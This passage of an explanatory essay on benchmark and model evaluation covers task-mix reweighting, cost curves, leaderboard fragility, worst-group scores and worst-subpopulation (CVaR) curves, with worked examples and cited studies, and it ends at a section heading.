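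The list of environments matters even more. Suppose the evaluator again splits billing questions into seven topics and technical faults into two, without changing any scores, and makes every weighting of the ten resulting environments equally likely. On average, seven tenths of the weight falls on billing, and Model 1 leads under about 65% of weightings. Someone who saw only the 10% figure would draw the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only the 65% figure, though both come from the same six scores.

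The share is a real probability only if the sampling reflects somebody's beliefs about the future mix. Even then, it omits the size of the lead. If C makes up 5% of the mix in two months out of three and 30% in the third, with B still at 20%, Model 1 leads in most months. But it trails by about 0.5 points on average, because it loses by much more in the third month than it wins by in the others. A user with beliefs that definite is better off comparing expected scores. For everyone else, the boundary ("Model 2 leads once fraud passes 11.9%") is more useful than the share, because readers can compare it with their own estimate of the mix.

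### Cost curves for two kinds of error

Weight sweeps are older than language models. In 2000, Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost against the balance of the two classes and the costs of the two kinds of error.

Take a program that flags messages as fraudulent. Let p be the share of messages that are fraudulent, m the cost of missing one and f the cost of a false alarm. The horizontal axis of the plot combines all three:

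x = pm / (pm + (1 − p)f)

If FN is the share of fraudulent messages that the program misses and FP is the share of honest ones that it flags, its expected cost is

cost = x · FN + (1 − x) · FP

A cost of 1 is the cost of a classifier getting every message wrong. Each classifier is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The line's height at x is a weighted average over two environments, honest messages and fraudulent ones, with x as the weight on fraud.

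Suppose one detector misses 40% of frauds and flags 5% of honest messages, and a second misses 10% and flags 20%. Their weighted error rates are equal at x = 1/3, where the miss rate gets a third of the weight and the false alarm rate gets the rest. If 5% of messages are fraudulent, that weighting means a missed fraud costs 9.5 times as much as a false alarm. The second detector's errors cost less in total only when the ratio is higher than that.

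The plot also shows when neither detector is worth using. Flagging nothing costs x, which is less than the first detector's cost when x is below about 0.08. Doubling the relative cost of missing a fraud has the same effect on x as doubling the ratio of fraudulent to honest messages. A single axis can therefore cover uncertainty about both the mix of messages and the importance of errors, and a user can read off the best detector without separating the two.

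Cost curves assume that the two error rates don't change with the mix, and they handle only one domain at a time. *Multi-domain performance analysis with scores tailored to user preferences* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) extends the idea to classifiers that operate in several domains. Its plot is a square whose horizontal axis gives the relative importance of the two kinds of correct answer and whose vertical axis gives the relative importance of the two kinds of error. Each point in the square corresponds to a score, with ordinary accuracy at the centre. Colours show, for each point, which domain is hardest, which has the most influence on the average, and which one's removal raises the average most.

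An evaluator who changes the metric may also change how much each domain counts, without noticing. Suppose two domains have 1,000 messages each, with 100 frauds in the first and 10 in the second, and a detector finds 90 of the frauds in the first and 5 in the second. The domains count equally towards overall accuracy because they have the same number of messages. For recall, the share of frauds found, the first domain counts ten times as much because it has ten times as many frauds. The pooled recall is therefore 86.4%, while the plain average of the two domains' recalls is 70%.

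### Differences in difficulty

Some evaluators don't know which topics their users' tasks will cover, but have an idea of how hard the tasks will be. For this situation, Sun and colleagues give a limit on how misleading a benchmark can be. If D(benchmark) is one model's average lead over another on the benchmark and D(target) is its lead on the tasks that matter to the user, then

|D(benchmark) − D(target)| ≤ L · W

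Here L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes along the 0-to-1 difficulty scale. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of tasks, which is the smallest average distance the benchmark's questions must move along the scale to match the target's distribution. If a question moves a distance d, the lead at its new position differs from the lead at its old one by at most L times d. Averaging over all the questions gives the bound.

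For example, half of a benchmark's questions might have difficulty 0.2 and half 0.4, while a user's tasks are evenly divided between 0.4 and 0.8. Moving the first half by 0.2 and the second half by 0.4 turns one mix into the other with the smallest possible average shift, so W is 0.3. If the lead changes by at most 5 points for every 0.1 of difficulty, L is 50 points, and the lead on the user's tasks can differ from the lead on the benchmark by at most 15 points. A model that leads by 20 points on the benchmark must therefore also lead on the user's tasks. A model that leads by 10 points may well do so too, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

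The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of L, which differs for every pair of models. If the lead jumps at some difficulty, L has no finite value and the bound doesn't apply. The method also treats the lead as a function of difficulty alone. If two sets of tasks are equally hard but cover different subjects, W is zero even if one model is better at the first set and the other at the second.

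Sun and colleagues measured W for 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. They estimated the difficulty of each question mostly from the results of 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, but used published results for tests of AI agents. W ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, a small test for agents, to 0.178 for ScienceQA, a school-science test. It was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks.

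These distances measure how far each benchmark is from a uniform spread of difficulty, the default that Sun and colleagues recommend to evaluators without better information. They don't measure how far each one is from what any real user needs. A perfectly uniform benchmark would have a distance of zero in this survey, but its distance from the work of a user whose tasks all have difficulty 0.9 would be 0.41.

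The survey also found that in 8 of the 25 benchmarks, at least a tenth of the difficulty scale contained no questions. The widest gap, in a 40-question mathematics test, covered 22% of the scale. Reweighting can't fill these gaps because it only changes how much existing questions count. Sun and colleagues used a language model to rewrite existing questions to fit the gaps. Adding three new questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of each benchmark's three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

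### Rankings from users' votes

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking, which is therefore based on whatever mix of prompts visitors enter. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mix affects the ranking, using 135,634 judgements of 53 language models from April to July 2025.

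They grouped the prompts into 400 narrow topics with the help of language models, then sorted these into 53 categories under eight broad headings. Programming and software development made up about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of them. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for language models.

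Jung and colleagues then ranked the models within each category by their share of wins and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was only 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

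Some models ranked much higher for one kind of task than they did overall. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. A company choosing a model for either task by the overall ranking would probably have passed over these models.

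Rankings are noisier in small categories, so some of the disagreement must be due to chance. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by pulling extreme results from small samples towards the average. They also repeated the grouping with different numbers of topics, and 86% of the prompts they compared stayed in the same type of category, either one with unusual rankings or one with typical rankings. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one particular way of sorting prompts, though this check doesn't remove the noise in individual categories.

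Reweighting also can't correct what the votes measure. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the answers to 2,143 mathematics prompts. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both were right, they still picked a winner in 56% of cases, apparently because of differences in style. A user who gives mathematics more weight therefore gets a ranking that depends more on which mathematical answers people liked, which is related to accuracy but not the same.

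Jung and colleagues built an interactive version of the ranking that lets people choose their own mix of tasks. Users select categories, exclude irrelevant topics within them and weight some more heavily than others, and the ranking updates immediately. They can also open individual prompts to check whether a category contains what its name suggests.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. Each had to choose one of ten models for a particular purpose, such as a tutoring chatbot or a task from their own job. One participant expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the categories they had selected. Another found that a category that seemed relevant included several topics unrelated to their work. One model had won every comparison in a mathematics-teaching category, but a participant disregarded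 this because there were so few votes. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching discounted a weakness in comparing decimals because students could do that themselves.

These interviews show that people with relevant experience can use a reweighting tool and have reasons for their choices. The study can't show whether those choices were better, because it had no comparison group and didn't follow up on how the chosen models performed. Jung and colleagues warn that users may pick weights that reflect narrow aims or a poor understanding of the task.

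### Deleting votes as an extreme reweighting

Some rankings can change without any noticeable change in the mix. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. Removing three changed which models made the top five.

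Deletion is a form of reweighting in which the weights apply to individual votes. Chatbot Arena's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The fitting procedure chooses the strengths that maximise the weighted sum of the log probabilities of all the votes' outcomes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. In the ordinary ranking, every vote has the same weight. Deleting a vote sets its weight to zero and slightly increases each remaining vote's share of the total weight.

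Testing every pair of votes, let alone every larger set, would take too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each vote's weight would alter the gap between two models. They then removed the votes with the greatest estimated influence and fitted the ranking again. Because they refitted the ranking, every reversal they report is real. The method can miss reversals, though, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

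The help desk example shows how removing a few test cases differs from changing the task mix. If the test has 1,000 cases, Model 1 gets 875 right and Model 2 gets 868. Removing eight billing questions that only Model 1 answered correctly puts Model 2 ahead, by 868 to 867, but lowers billing's share of the test only from 70% to 69.8%. A sweep over environments would still show Model 1 ahead at this mix, because it holds the score within each environment fixed.

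Removing two particular votes from the Chatbot Arena data doesn't reflect how anyone uses AI. The two votes were also unusual because in both, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a model ranked far below it, in 43rd or 45th place. The finding is therefore weak evidence that users with different needs should choose different models, and much better evidence that the top two were almost level and that a leaderboard should have presented them as tied.

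Some rankings were less fragile. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes (0.09%) in an arena for questions about images, and 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) in one for web search. In MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, it required removing 92 of 3,355 (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and more careful judges explain the difference. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would make any ranking harder to overturn.

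### Where reweighting hardly matters

Some rankings change very little when evaluators alter the weights. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require external tools, and averaged nine metrics into one score. They then left out each metric in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight, and replaced the mean with the median. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, never fell below 0.974. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means only one pair changed places. The top three models were always the same.

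FinTrace's check reweights aspects of performance rather than tasks, so it isn't direct evidence about task mixes. The changes were also mild, since leaving out one of nine metrics only raises the weight of each of the others from 11.1% to 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall, but GPT-5.4 scored better on factually correct final answers. GPT-5.4 takes the lead if that metric has more than about 48% of the weight and the other eight share the rest equally. A bank that cares mostly about correct answers could reasonably choose such a weighting.

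*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models write test questions for one another and answer them, over 3,600 rounds. It combined each model's scores for asking and answering using five weights on asking, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 was best in both roles, so it had to come first at every weight. The order below it did change, with a DeepSeek model ranking second when only answering counted but fifth at the other four weights.

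LivingArena also tests how the task mix affects rankings. In one tournament, the models chose freely which of six subjects to ask about. Chen and colleagues then ran a separate tournament for each subject and combined the six with equal weight. The two overall rankings had a correlation of 0.976, and no model moved by more than one place. The rankings within subjects were much less alike. GPT-5.2 was first in humanities and social science and ninth or tenth in everything else. That difference may mean little, because the models answered 98.3% of the humanities questions correctly, which left almost nothing to separate them. A ranking based on a broad mix of subjects can therefore be stable and still be a poor guide for someone who needs a model for only one subject.

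How much tasks disagree explains much of why some rankings are more stable than others. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured both in seven benchmarks that rank models by their average score. Their measure of disagreement, diversity, is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the tasks' rankings show no agreement. To measure instability, they considered replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, and searched for the amounts that would change the overall ranking most.

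Random answers act as a change of weights. If a task keeps a share α of its correct answers, a model that scored s on it now scores

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that anyone would get on the random answers. Since p is the same for every model, it can't affect the ranking, and what remains is the original score with a weight of α. Zhang and Hardt let α fall to 1% or lower, so one task could count at least 100 times as much as another. Their measure of instability is thus the result of a weight sweep that looks for the worst case over a very wide range.

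Rankings were less stable on benchmarks with more diverse tasks. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 when instability was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order. The worst weighting reversed 54% of pairs in OpenLLM, a varied benchmark with a diversity of 0.82, and 11% in GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16. Even in GLUE, one model moved by 72% of the length of the ranking.

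The more the order of the models differs between tasks, the more the overall ranking almost inevitably depends on the weights. If the order is the same on every task, no weighting can change it. Zhang and Hardt call the added noise an irrelevant change because it leaves the order of the models within each task unchanged. But the weight on a task is highly relevant to a user whose work resembles that task more than the others. An evaluator could make a benchmark more stable by removing the tasks whose rankings differ from the rest, but this would also remove the evidence that a different model is better for some users.

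## Reporting each named group and the worst of them

Publishing a separate score for each named group, such as each language or age band, shows how results differ between tasks and users without requiring a choice of weights. It is the most common alternative to a single average. Many evaluators also highlight the lowest score, called the worst-group score.

The worst-group score is the low end of the range that a weight sweep would cover, because no weighting of the groups can produce a lower average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this fact for training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. To prepare a model for the worst possible mix of groups, they only need to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

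The mix at that end of the range is usually unrealistic. At the help desk, Model 1's worst-group score of 50 applies only to a company that receives nothing but fraud reports. If fraud never exceeds 30% of queries, Model 1's lowest possible average is 71, at a mix of 30% fraud and 70% technical faults, and Model 2's is 84.2. The worst-group score is a lower bound for every user, as long as the scores within groups hold, but it can be far below the lowest average a user would realistically get.

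### Face analysis and model cards

A study of face analysis made tables of this kind well known. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by sex and by lighter or darker skin, and found these error rates:

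| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

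In the top row, each program was right about nine times in ten. The programs were wrong between a fifth and a third of the time for darker-skinned women, which a reader could not tell from that row alone.

The overall error rate in the top row also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government set of face images, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If the error rate in each group stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error on that mix would be about 2.2%, roughly a third of the figure in the table.

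The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the differences. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members of parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The tests date from 2017, so the figures are out of date, but the table's layout is still used.

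*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed making such tables routine. A model card is a one- or two-page document that a developer releases with a model. It states the model's intended uses and gives results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. The proposal had a precedent in medicine, where US regulators had required clinical trials to report results separately by age, race and gender since 1998. Model cards have no standard list of groups, because the relevant ones depend on what the model is for. Groups can be defined by recording equipment or physical surroundings as well as by kinds of people.

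### A benchmark scored by its worst groups

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, went a step further and made the worst group the headline score for several of their tests. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets in which models do markedly worse when the setting changes, for example when a tumour detector moves to a new hospital. The measure varies with the application:

- For identifying land use from satellite images, it is accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
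- For estimating wealth from satellite images, it is the weaker of the urban and rural results.
- For detecting toxic comments, it is the lowest accuracy on toxic or harmless comments that mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female.
- For predicting star ratings from product reviews, it is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, a level that about nine in ten of them reach or exceed.

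With thousands of reviewers, the result for the single worst one would mostly reflect a few odd reviews, which is a good reason to prefer a percentile.

A comment detector trained in the ordinary way was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate in its worst group. The review model was 71.9% accurate on average and 53.8% accurate at the 10th percentile. In the land-use task, the standard model was 32.3% accurate in its worst region.

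The comment task defines groups by whom a comment mentions, and those people may be neither its author nor its readers. A developer could do well on this measure and still serve Muslim users badly, so a table by group needs to state whose experience it describes.

### Current results for face recognition and language models

In 2019, NIST published a study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. NIST found that the accuracy of most algorithms varied between demographic groups. However, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, the most accurate algorithms for identifying a person from a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

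NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now includes a running table, last updated in March 2025. One part covers false matches, in which an algorithm links photographs of two different people. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then measures the rate in 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The table gives the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them. It also compares the highest rate with the arithmetic and geometric means of the group rates.

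The choice of average can greatly change how bad the worst group looks. Suppose four groups have false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 81 per 100,000. The arithmetic mean is 21, so the worst group's rate is about 3.9 times the mean. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four rates, is 3, so the worst group's rate is 27 times the mean. The worst group's rate also raises the arithmetic mean it is compared with, so with four groups that ratio can never exceed 4.

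NIST lists missed matches separately, by region of birth. These errors depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting of dark skin can raise a group's error rate, and so can a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people. Part of a group's bad result may therefore come from how the photos were taken.

Developers of language models often report results by language. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's tests, included school-science questions in English and five African languages. GPT-4o answered 94.8% correctly in English and 65.8% in Yoruba, its weakest language. The older GPT-4 did worst in Amharic, at 27.4%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in Northern Sotho, at 37.4%. Ranking the three models by worst-group score would therefore compare results in three different languages. It would also put GPT-4o mini ahead of GPT-4, although GPT-4 scored higher in Swahili, with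 83.5% to GPT-4o mini's 76.9%.

The 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported results on professionally translated versions of MMLU, a test of academic subjects. According to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a trade-press account, one version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than OpenAI's earlier o3 in every language. The version with extended reasoning did slightly better than o3 in eight languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, and slightly worse in five, including French and Arabic. Whether the extended-reasoning version ranks above o3 therefore depends on the mix of languages, which an average would have hidden.

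Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has a table for its late-2026 models, covering 15 of the 42 languages in a translated version of MMLU. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's score in English. A selection:

| | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
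| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

All four models score lowest in Yoruba. Haiku scores 87.0% in Yoruba but averages 96.3% across the 14 languages other than English, so the average obscures the low score. The best model has nearly closed the gap on this test, but multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model writes or converses in a language.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also has sections on two multilingual tests and on a benchmark for social bias in question answering. As in the WILDS comment task, the groups in the bias benchmark are people mentioned in the text, while the language tables are closer to a division by user.

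### How the list of groups changes the result

The worst-group score depends on how finely the evaluator divides people. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's worst-group accuracy is 89.3% if the groups are women and men, 87.1% if they are people with lighter and darker skin, and 79.2% if they are the four combinations. A group's accuracy is an average over its parts, so at least one part must do no better than the whole. Splitting groups can therefore lower the worst-group score but can't raise it. A developer who names a few broad groups will tend to get a better score than one who names many, and noise in small groups makes the difference larger.

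Separate tables for each characteristic can completely hide a bad result. Suppose a service has four equally sized groups of users. It scores 95 for younger northerners and older southerners, and 65 for older northerners and younger southerners. A table by region shows 80 for both regions, and a table by age shows 80 for both age bands. Neither table shows that the service scores 65 for half of its users.

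Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. The judges considered sex and race separately, so they missed that Black women had no chance of either job.

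Crossing the characteristics exposes these cases, but the number of groups grows quickly. NIST's 50 groups come from three characteristics, and adding one more with two values would make 100. Some evaluators let groups overlap instead, as Koh and colleagues do with comments that mention several identities. The groups' shares then add up to more than 100%, so multiplying each score by its share and adding the results doesn't give the overall average. Wu and Bodhwani warn against calculating it this way.

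The characteristics on the list may also be the wrong ones. *Benchmarking bias* (2023) argues that model cards for medical imaging should cover technical, environmental and biological factors as well as social ones. Group size doesn't indicate which groups to add, because some small subgroups are very easy, as Maxson and colleagues point out. A table also can't show a failure in a group that nobody thought to name.

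### Training a model for its worst group

Publishing worst-group scores gives developers a reason to train for them. The usual method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more training weight to groups on which the model does badly. At each step it multiplies the weight of group k by e^(ηℓₖ), where ℓₖ is the group's current loss and η controls how quickly the weights change, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to about 33% and 67%.

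For one task, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appeared against water. After ordinary training, the model was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate in the worst group, because it relied partly on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

Group DRO did much better when the researchers stopped training early. A model that fits every training example perfectly has no loss in any group, so changing the groups' weights has almost no effect. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on the birds rose to 86.0%, and average accuracy fell to 93.2%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 41.1% to 88.3% in recognising hair colour, and from 65.7% to 77.7% in judging whether sentences contradict each other.

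The results on WILDS were much less encouraging. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but scored below ordinary training on the other nine datasets. Those nine test models on hospitals, years, users or other settings absent from the training data, which is harder than handling a change in the proportions of familiar groups.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested the idea on hospital records. They used three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. For each task, they divided patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared one ordinary model for everybody with four alternatives:

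- a separate model for each group
- training on equal amounts of data from each group
- choosing the version of a model with the best worst-group result
- five forms of group DRO

None of the alternatives consistently beat the ordinary model, whether in the worst group, in each group or overall. In the largest database, equal amounts of data made the predicted risks of death more accurate for Black patients, and separate models did the same for patients under 45. But group DRO aimed at age groups tended to make predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require more records from that group or more informative measurements.

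They caution that they used flexible models and large datasets, and divided patients by only one characteristic at a time. Dividing them by all three at once would have produced 60 groups in the largest database. About 163 of its 8,189 Black patients died, an average of roughly 14 for each combination of age and sex. Only about three of those 14 deaths would fall in the quarter of the data reserved for testing, far too few to judge a model.

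These findings are compatible if the remedy depends on why a group does badly. Giving more weight to photographs that break the pattern can teach a model to stop relying on the background, but extra weight can't add information that a patient's record lacks. *Change is Hard*, a later study by Yang and colleagues, also suggests that the cause matters. It compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved worst-group results under some kinds of shift but not others.

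### What a minimum leaves out

The worst-group score depends on only one group. A model that scores 79 on fraud reports and 99 on everything else would rank below one that scores 80 on everything, although most companies would surely prefer the first. The score also doesn't account for the group's size. Model 1's score is 50 whether fraud reports are 10% of the help desk's queries or 0.1%. Listing each group's size and score beside the minimum largely solves both problems.

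A group that is hard for every system causes more trouble. Suppose the help desk adds a category of messages so garbled that no model handles more than 40% of them correctly, and both models score 40%. Their worst-group scores are now equal, so the 30-point difference on fraud reports no longer affects the comparison. Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that noisy labels can also cause problems in training, because a model trained to improve its worst-group performance may fit the noise in a group with unusually noisy labels.

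The choice of metric can make a group look hard. In Pfohl and colleagues' largest database, 4.08% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.61% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that knew only a group's death rate, p, and gave everyone in the group that risk would have an average loss of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.170 for the older group and 0.037 for the younger one. By this measure, the model appears to serve older patients much worse even when it has equally little information about both groups. The researchers also measured AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Patients aged 18 to 30 tied with the oldest group for the lowest AUC, at 0.73. One of the researchers' versions of group DRO subtracts the baseline loss from each group's actual loss before deciding which group is worst.

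A more general remedy is to compare each group's score with what is achievable for that group. For the land-use task, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on data that included images from the later test period. Its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the standard model, so at least 16 points of the standard model's shortfall were avoidable.

An evaluator without such a model can use the best available system in each group as the reference. With the garbled messages included, Model 1 trails the best score by 0, 6, 30 and 0 points in the four groups, and Model 2 by 7, 0, 0 and 0. Model 1's largest shortfall is 30 points and Model 2's is 7, so the garbled messages no longer hide the difference. However, the reference can change when a new system is added, and if every current system does badly in a group, the shortfalls there will look small.

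### The gap between groups or the level of the worst

Evaluators who want a single figure for group performance usually report either the worst group's score or the gap between the best and worst groups. A bad system can have a small gap. If it scores 70 for every group, it has no gap, but every group would do better with a system that scores 95 for some and 85 for others. Developers can also close a gap by making results worse for the better-served groups. Pfohl and colleagues note that training methods that force equal performance often help no group and can reduce accuracy for all of them.

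The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses a similar argument to defend face recognition. It cites an algorithm whose false match rate was 10 times as high for Black women as for white men, and points out that the higher rate was only 0.1%. The association represents the industry, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that a ratio alone doesn't show how often errors occur.

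Whether a false match rate of 0.1% is low depends on the use. For unlocking a phone, it means one stranger in 1,000 from the same group could get in. But a database search makes many comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons against entries from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is about 63% at a rate of 0.1% and about 10% at 0.01%. In such a search, a tenfold gap between two small rates can mean that innocent people in one group face far more false accusations than those in another. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't make separate comparisons, so evaluators have to test those directly.

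Gaps between groups matter in their own right when a system distributes something limited or imposes a burden. If a hospital gives places in a care programme to the patients with the highest predicted risk, a group whose risk the model underestimates will lose places to others, even if the model is fairly accurate for everyone. When serving one person well takes nothing from another, as with a translation tool, how well the system works for each group matters more than the gap.

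The apparent size of a gap also depends on whether the evaluator compares successes or errors. If a model scores 90% in English and 87% of that in Yoruba, its Yoruba score is 78.3%, but its error rate more than doubles, from 10% to 21.7%. Anthropic's table uses ratios of successes and NIST's uses ratios of errors, so similar underlying differences will look more alarming in NIST's.

If there is room for only one kind of figure, it is better to report each group's score than the gaps between groups, because readers can calculate any gap from the scores but can't recover the scores from a gap alone. Suppose one model scores 92% in English and 96% of that in Swahili, while another scores 85% in English and 99% of that in Swahili. A table of ratios would make the second model look better for Swahili speakers, but the first answers about 88% of their questions correctly and the second about 84%.

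## Worst-case performance as a function of subpopulation size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) set a minimum subpopulation size instead of listing groups in advance, so that they can catch failures in groups nobody thought to list. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, they look for a model's worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the tested population, for each α between 0 and 1. The worst-subpopulation curve plots that loss, or the corresponding accuracy, against α.

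The evaluator still has to choose the attributes, Z, by which subpopulations can differ. Z might contain a person's age and region, or the length of a prompt. The conditional loss μ(Z) is the average loss among cases with the same attributes. If P is the mix of attributes in the tested population, another mix Q counts as a large enough subpopulation when

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′

for some a of at least α, where Q′ is the mix among everyone left over. The worst-case loss W(α) is the highest average of μ(Z) over all such mixes Q.

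At the help desk, Z can be the environment: billing questions (A), technical faults (B) or fraud reports (C). Both models do worst on C and best on A, so they have the same worst subpopulations.

| Share α | Worst subpopulation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all of C | 50 | 80 |
| 0.2 | C and half of B | 65 | 83 |
| 0.3 | C and B | 70 | 84 |
| 0.5 | C, B and two sevenths of A | 80 | 85.6 |
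| 0.9 | C, B and six sevenths of A | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| 1 | all queries | 87.5 | 86.8 |

Above α = 0.3, Model 1's worst-case accuracy is 95 − 7.5/α and Model 2's is 88 − 1.2/α. The curves cross at α = 0.9, so Model 1 is ahead only for subpopulations that include more than 90% of queries.

The curve also works as a weight sweep. A subpopulation that makes up at least α of the test can't give any environment more than 1/α times its original share, so the accuracy at α = 0.5 is the lowest average over every mix in which no environment's share more than doubles. If fraud reports rise from 10% to 30% of queries, their share triples, and the relevant point is α = 1/3, where Model 1's worst-case accuracy is 72.5%. Its accuracy was higher, at 77.0%, on the earlier mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, because that mix has fewer technical faults than the worst one.

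### Why the curve is a tail average

To build the worst subpopulation of a given size, an evaluator can sort the cases from highest to lowest conditional loss and take the first α share. Replacing any of these cases with a later one cannot raise the average loss, and neither can adding more cases. W(α) is therefore the mean conditional loss in the worst α share of the population. Financial analysts call this tail average the conditional value at risk (CVaR) and use it to describe how much a portfolio loses in its worst periods. When α is 1, the tail is the whole population, so W(1) is the ordinary average loss.

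The same quantity has a formula that doesn't require sorting:

W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }

Here η is a trial cutoff, and (x)₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Model 1's losses in A, B and C are 5, 20 and 50. With α = 0.3 and a cutoff of 20, only fraud reports exceed the cutoff, by 30 points. They make up 10% of queries, so the formula gives 20 + 3/0.3 = 30, or an accuracy of 70%. A cutoff of 25 gives 33.3, and a cutoff of zero gives 41.7. The best cutoff is the loss that separates the worst α share from the rest.

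When many cases are tied at the cutoff, as with technical faults at α = 0.2, the usual convention is to count only as much of the tied block as is needed to fill the tail. *Hidden Tails* (2026) follows this convention. Papers differ in which direction they measure α, so it is worth checking. *Hidden Tails* writes α = 0.95 for the worst 5%, which would be α = 0.05 here.

### The smallest share that passes

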